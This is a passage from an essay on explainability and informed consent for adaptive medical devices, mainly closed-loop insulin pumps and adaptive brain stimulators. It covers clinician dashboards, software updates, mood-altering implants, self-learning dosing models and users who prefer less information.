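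Training also has limits. The users in Scotland had to complete online modules, pass a quiz and attend a one-hour group session, but many still needed help reading their data and changing their settings. One avoided analysing the data for fear of going down "a massive rabbit hole", and preferred someone else to look. Another trusted advice more if the person giving it had studied that user's results. Lawton and colleagues point out that most guidance on these systems reflects clinicians' opinions rather than users' experience.

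Language models might help explain a device's decisions to users. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes one that explains insulin decisions in plain words, including how safety limits affected them. Human evaluators judged more than 90% of its explanations consistent with the sensor data and with good diabetes teaching. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show whether the explanations were faithful or whether users understood their treatment better.

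### Clinically meaningful explainability

Schopp, D'Imperio and their co-authors think developers have been producing the wrong kind of explanation. They propose "clinically meaningful explainability", meaning explanations that clinicians and patients can interpret, act on and use in medical reasoning. If a model recommended the first settings for a patient's brain stimulator, the explanation would cover which of the patient's data the model used, how similar settings had worked before, what published research supports the choice, and what the risks are.

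Much of this is evidence about the treatment rather than about the model. A doctor could discuss it with a patient even if the model was opaque, and it matches what most of the interviewed clinicians asked for. Feature attributions would still be useful for showing which signals influenced a recommendation.

Schopp and colleagues have sketched a design called NeuroXplain, which adds a dashboard to the Summit RC+S, a Medtronic research implant. The dashboard would show clinicians timestamped brain signals, the patient's activity, symptoms such as stiffness, and the current stimulation settings. It would also show each recommendation with its expected benefit, possible side effects and supporting evidence. Clinicians would approve recommendations at routine appointments and label them "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the developers would use these labels to improve the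 model.

The dashboard is only a design so far. The published picture of it uses dummy data, and the paper reports no test with clinicians or patients. Schopp and colleagues call for such tests to check whether the explanations are faithful and whether they improve decisions.

The design also has some difficulties that a test would need to address:

- The detector in the Summit RC+S is linear and has eight dimensions, so an engineer can already read its weights. A post-hoc method would become necessary only if researchers replaced it with something more complex.
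- Technicians would be able to run several other models on the recordings to get a fuller explanation. But a model that doesn't control the stimulation can only describe patterns in the patient's data, not why the implant acted.
- Labels for plausibility would train the model to agree with clinicians. This might remove absurd recommendations, but it could also remove surprising ones that would have helped. Labels based on how patients fared would be better.

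Patients would get much less than clinicians: an off switch and a plain-language display of the therapy's status. Schopp and colleagues think that, depending on their condition, patients should not be "confronted with decisions about the stimulation paradigm". That makes sense for frequent adjustments, which could burden someone with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. It can't apply to the choice between adaptive and conventional stimulation, because that choice is what the patient consents to. Schopp and colleagues call on regulators to set the minimum explanation that consent requires, but don't propose one.

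### An insulin pump, question by question

A user's questions change over the life of a device. The example in the table is a hypothetical hybrid closed-loop insulin pump, in which an opaque network computes the dose within limits like those of Control-IQ. "Hybrid" means that the user still enters her meals. The last column covers only feature attribution, such as SHAP scores.

| When | The user's question | Information that answers it | Can attribution supply it? |
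|---|---|---|---|
| Before acceptance | What glucose level does the pump aim for? | The target range in each mode | No |
| | What is the most it can give, and when does it stop? | The fixed limits | No |
| | How often do people like me have severe lows on it? | Trial results and monitoring after release | No |
| | What will it do if I run, skip dinner or get a fever? | Simulated days, or records of many users in those situations | Partly: average scores can show which inputs matter, but not how much the dose will change |
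| During use | What is it doing now? | A status symbol, the forecast and the insulin still active | No |
| | Should I step in? | Alerts, a finger-prick test and a rule for when to take over | No |
| After an unexpected action | Was the sensor right? | A finger-prick test at the time, compared with the log | No |
| | Why did it give that dose? | The log, any limit that applied, and a rerun of the model with one input changed | Partly, if the method has passed tests on this model |
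| | Will it happen again? | Reruns on similar nights and reports from other users | Partly: scores may help an engineer find the cause |
| After an update | What has changed? | Old and new doses computed from the same readings | No |
| | Is it still as safe? | New trial or monitoring results | No |
| | Can I refuse it or go back? | The manufacturer's terms and its support for the old version | No |

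Attribution scores are most useful after an unexpected action, but even then the log is the better place to start. Suppose a user wakes with low glucose after her pump gave a large correction dose at 2:00 a.m. If the log shows a sudden jump from 120 to 210 mg/dL at 1:50, and she remembers lying on the sensor, a faulty reading is the likely cause, and attribution scores would add nothing.

The scores are more useful if the readings were normal. They might attribute most of the output to the time of day, which would suggest that the network had learned an overnight pattern from other people's data. An engineer could check this by rerunning the model with the time changed to the afternoon. The user would then have good reason to ask for a lower overnight limit or to stop using the automatic mode.

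### When an update calls for fresh consent

If an update changes the policy a pump user accepted, her original consent may no longer cover what the pump does. The clinic or manufacturer should ask for her consent again if the update changes the pump's aim, range of actions, limits, likely failures or override, or who controls it, by enough that a reasonable user might now refuse. For other updates, telling her is enough. If users had to sign after every software correction, they would soon agree without reading.

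The manufacturer can run both versions on the user's own recordings to measure how much the doses have changed. A month contains about 8,640 doses. Suppose the new version agrees closely with the old one on 8,600 of them but gives larger doses for the other 40, all after exercise. The average difference would be tiny, but someone who runs every evening would want to know about those 40. The report should therefore show the largest differences and the situations in which they occur.

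The recordings can show that the two versions would give different doses, but not how she would have fared on the new one, because her glucose would have taken a different course after the first different dose. For a large change, the manufacturer would need a new trial.

Urgent repairs are harder because waiting for each user to agree could get someone hurt. If the manufacturer finds a fault that can cause an overdose, tightening a safety limit immediately and explaining it afterwards seems justified, although less insulin carries its own risk of higher glucose. The manufacturer should get the user's agreement before loosening a limit.

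Users also need a real option to refuse an update. If the manufacturer stops supporting the old version the next day, a user who refuses the new one loses automatic dosing. She should hear about that possibility before she first accepts the pump.

### Devices that affect mood or judgement

A stimulator for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder can alter the state of mind in which the patient decides whether to keep it. If the current is too high, she may become hypomanic, feel better than she has for years and refuse to let anyone lower it. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) lists an Australian study of psychiatric symptoms after stimulation for Parkinson's disease whose title includes the words "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down".

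Asking her with the stimulator off doesn't necessarily give a truer answer, because her illness may distort her judgement then, just as the treatment may when the stimulator is on. Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, note that people with treatment-resistant depression often decide on surgery in a state of desperation and hopelessness, which can undermine consent.

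Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery to six months after it. Their desire to control the stimulator fell, while their sense of control over their lives rose. The most likely explanation is that people stop wanting to manage a treatment once it lets them do other things. But these results alone can't rule out that stimulation affected the desire itself, so a clinician shouldn't treat contentment with the device as renewed consent.

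An agreement made in advance can help. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients and clinicians discuss before treatment when each of them should be able to intervene, and that the patient name someone close to her who can help. The agreement could list early signs of trouble she recognises in herself, such as sleeping three hours a night or spending money recklessly, and specify what should happen next. Thomson and colleagues interviewed caregivers as well as patients because partners and relatives can observe important changes. A caregiver may report that the patient is behaving strangely when neither she nor the device has detected a problem.

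The researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues disagreed about how much control patients should have. In some trials, patients can switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time. Some researchers were wary of giving patients more control when the electrodes are in the brain's reward circuit, because patients might overstimulate themselves. One approach is to let the patient turn the device off but not turn the current up. One researcher proposed a button that lets a doctor reduce the current remotely, but immediately worried about a doctor controlling a patient from a distance.

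An advance agreement can't settle everything, because the user may sincerely change her mind, and a good mood doesn't by itself show that she has lost the capacity to decide. The clinician has to assess whether she understands the risks and can weigh them, perhaps on more than one day and at more than one device setting. A feature attribution could show that the device raised the current because a certain rhythm weakened, which might help the clinician correct the setting, but it wouldn't help determine whether she is currently able to consent.

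### Implants that are hard to remove

*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that many patients awaiting surgery likened the stimulator to a pacemaker or an insulin pump. The comparison with an insulin pump could mislead someone about how easily she can withdraw. A pump user who changes her mind can take the pump off, but removing an implant requires more surgery, although she can usually have it switched off.

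Before surgery, she therefore needs to know what she will be left with if she or someone else ends the treatment. A researcher told Muñoz and colleagues about a trial whose team thought it best to give participants rechargeable devices without sensing at the end, so that they could continue conventional stimulation for years. This may well have been the kindest option available, but a person who joined for the adaptive treatment would lose it. Insurers may also refuse to pay for new batteries if regulators haven't approved stimulation for the patient's condition.

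Patients can also lose long-term support when a company closes or drops a product, and Parsons and colleagues cite Second Sight and Autonomic Technologies as examples. One man they interviewed wondered what would happen if his physician retired or he moved to a city where no doctor understood his experimental device. A plan for these situations should name who will maintain the implant, who will pay, and what the implant will do if its adaptive software stops receiving support. Two of the people who declined adaptive stimulation had a more immediate concern, that they might never be able to have another MRI scan.

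### Models that adapt to their user

Some models keep learning after the user accepts them, so the policy can change without an update from the manufacturer. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program for people who inject insulin. Its developers have tested it only in simulation. The program learns separate rules for different meals. In one case, the rules for high glucose suggested that the person needed more insulin after dinner than after breakfast. The program shows its user the predicted ratio of insulin to carbohydrate and the amount of insulin still active, both familiar to people with diabetes.

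Familiar figures are a good way to show what the model currently recommends. They don't show how far it might move. Suppose a pump's model can raise the dose for a given meal by at most 5% a week. That sounds cautious, but after 15 weeks of increases in the same direction the dose would have grown by a factor of

$$1.05^{15} \approx 2.08$$

A user who accepted the weekly limit might not realise that it allows her doses to double in under four months. She also needs a limit on the total change, such as 20% above or below the setting she and her clinician chose, with any further change requiring their approval.

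A user whose pump keeps learning consents to a rule for learning as well as a rule for dosing. She should know which settings the model can change, what data it learns from, and how to restore an earlier version. The pump could also recompute its dose for a few fixed situations each month and show her the results: "For a 60-gram dinner at 120 mg/dL, the dose was 6.0 units in January and is 6.9 units now." She could then see how the dosing had changed without knowing how the model works. If she had been ill in February, she might suspect that the model had learned from an unusual month and ask her clinic to reset it.

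### Users who prefer not to know

Some people don't want much of this information, and there are good reasons not to force it on them. *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* found, in interviews with five teenagers, that seeing their data could build trust but also overwhelm and stress them. Some of the pump users in Scotland needed support to take a more passive part in their own care. A person who has managed diabetes for 30 years may want a closed-loop device so that she can think about the disease less.

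A user who doesn't want a full explanation can reasonably decline to hear how the model works, how its developers trained it or what the trials found in each age group, as long as she knows she can ask later. For her safety, she still needs to learn how to recognise a failed sensor and take over, because there may be nobody else to do it at night. A parent or partner who lives with her could learn this instead. If she lives alone, the clinic has good reason to insist that she show she can do it before the pump starts dosing automatically.

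Her preference may also change. In the interviews about daytime closed-loop use, many people discovered only after they came to trust the system that they wanted to tell it more about their day. A clinician could offer the details again at the three-month appointment, when the user has used the pump for a while and may have new questions.
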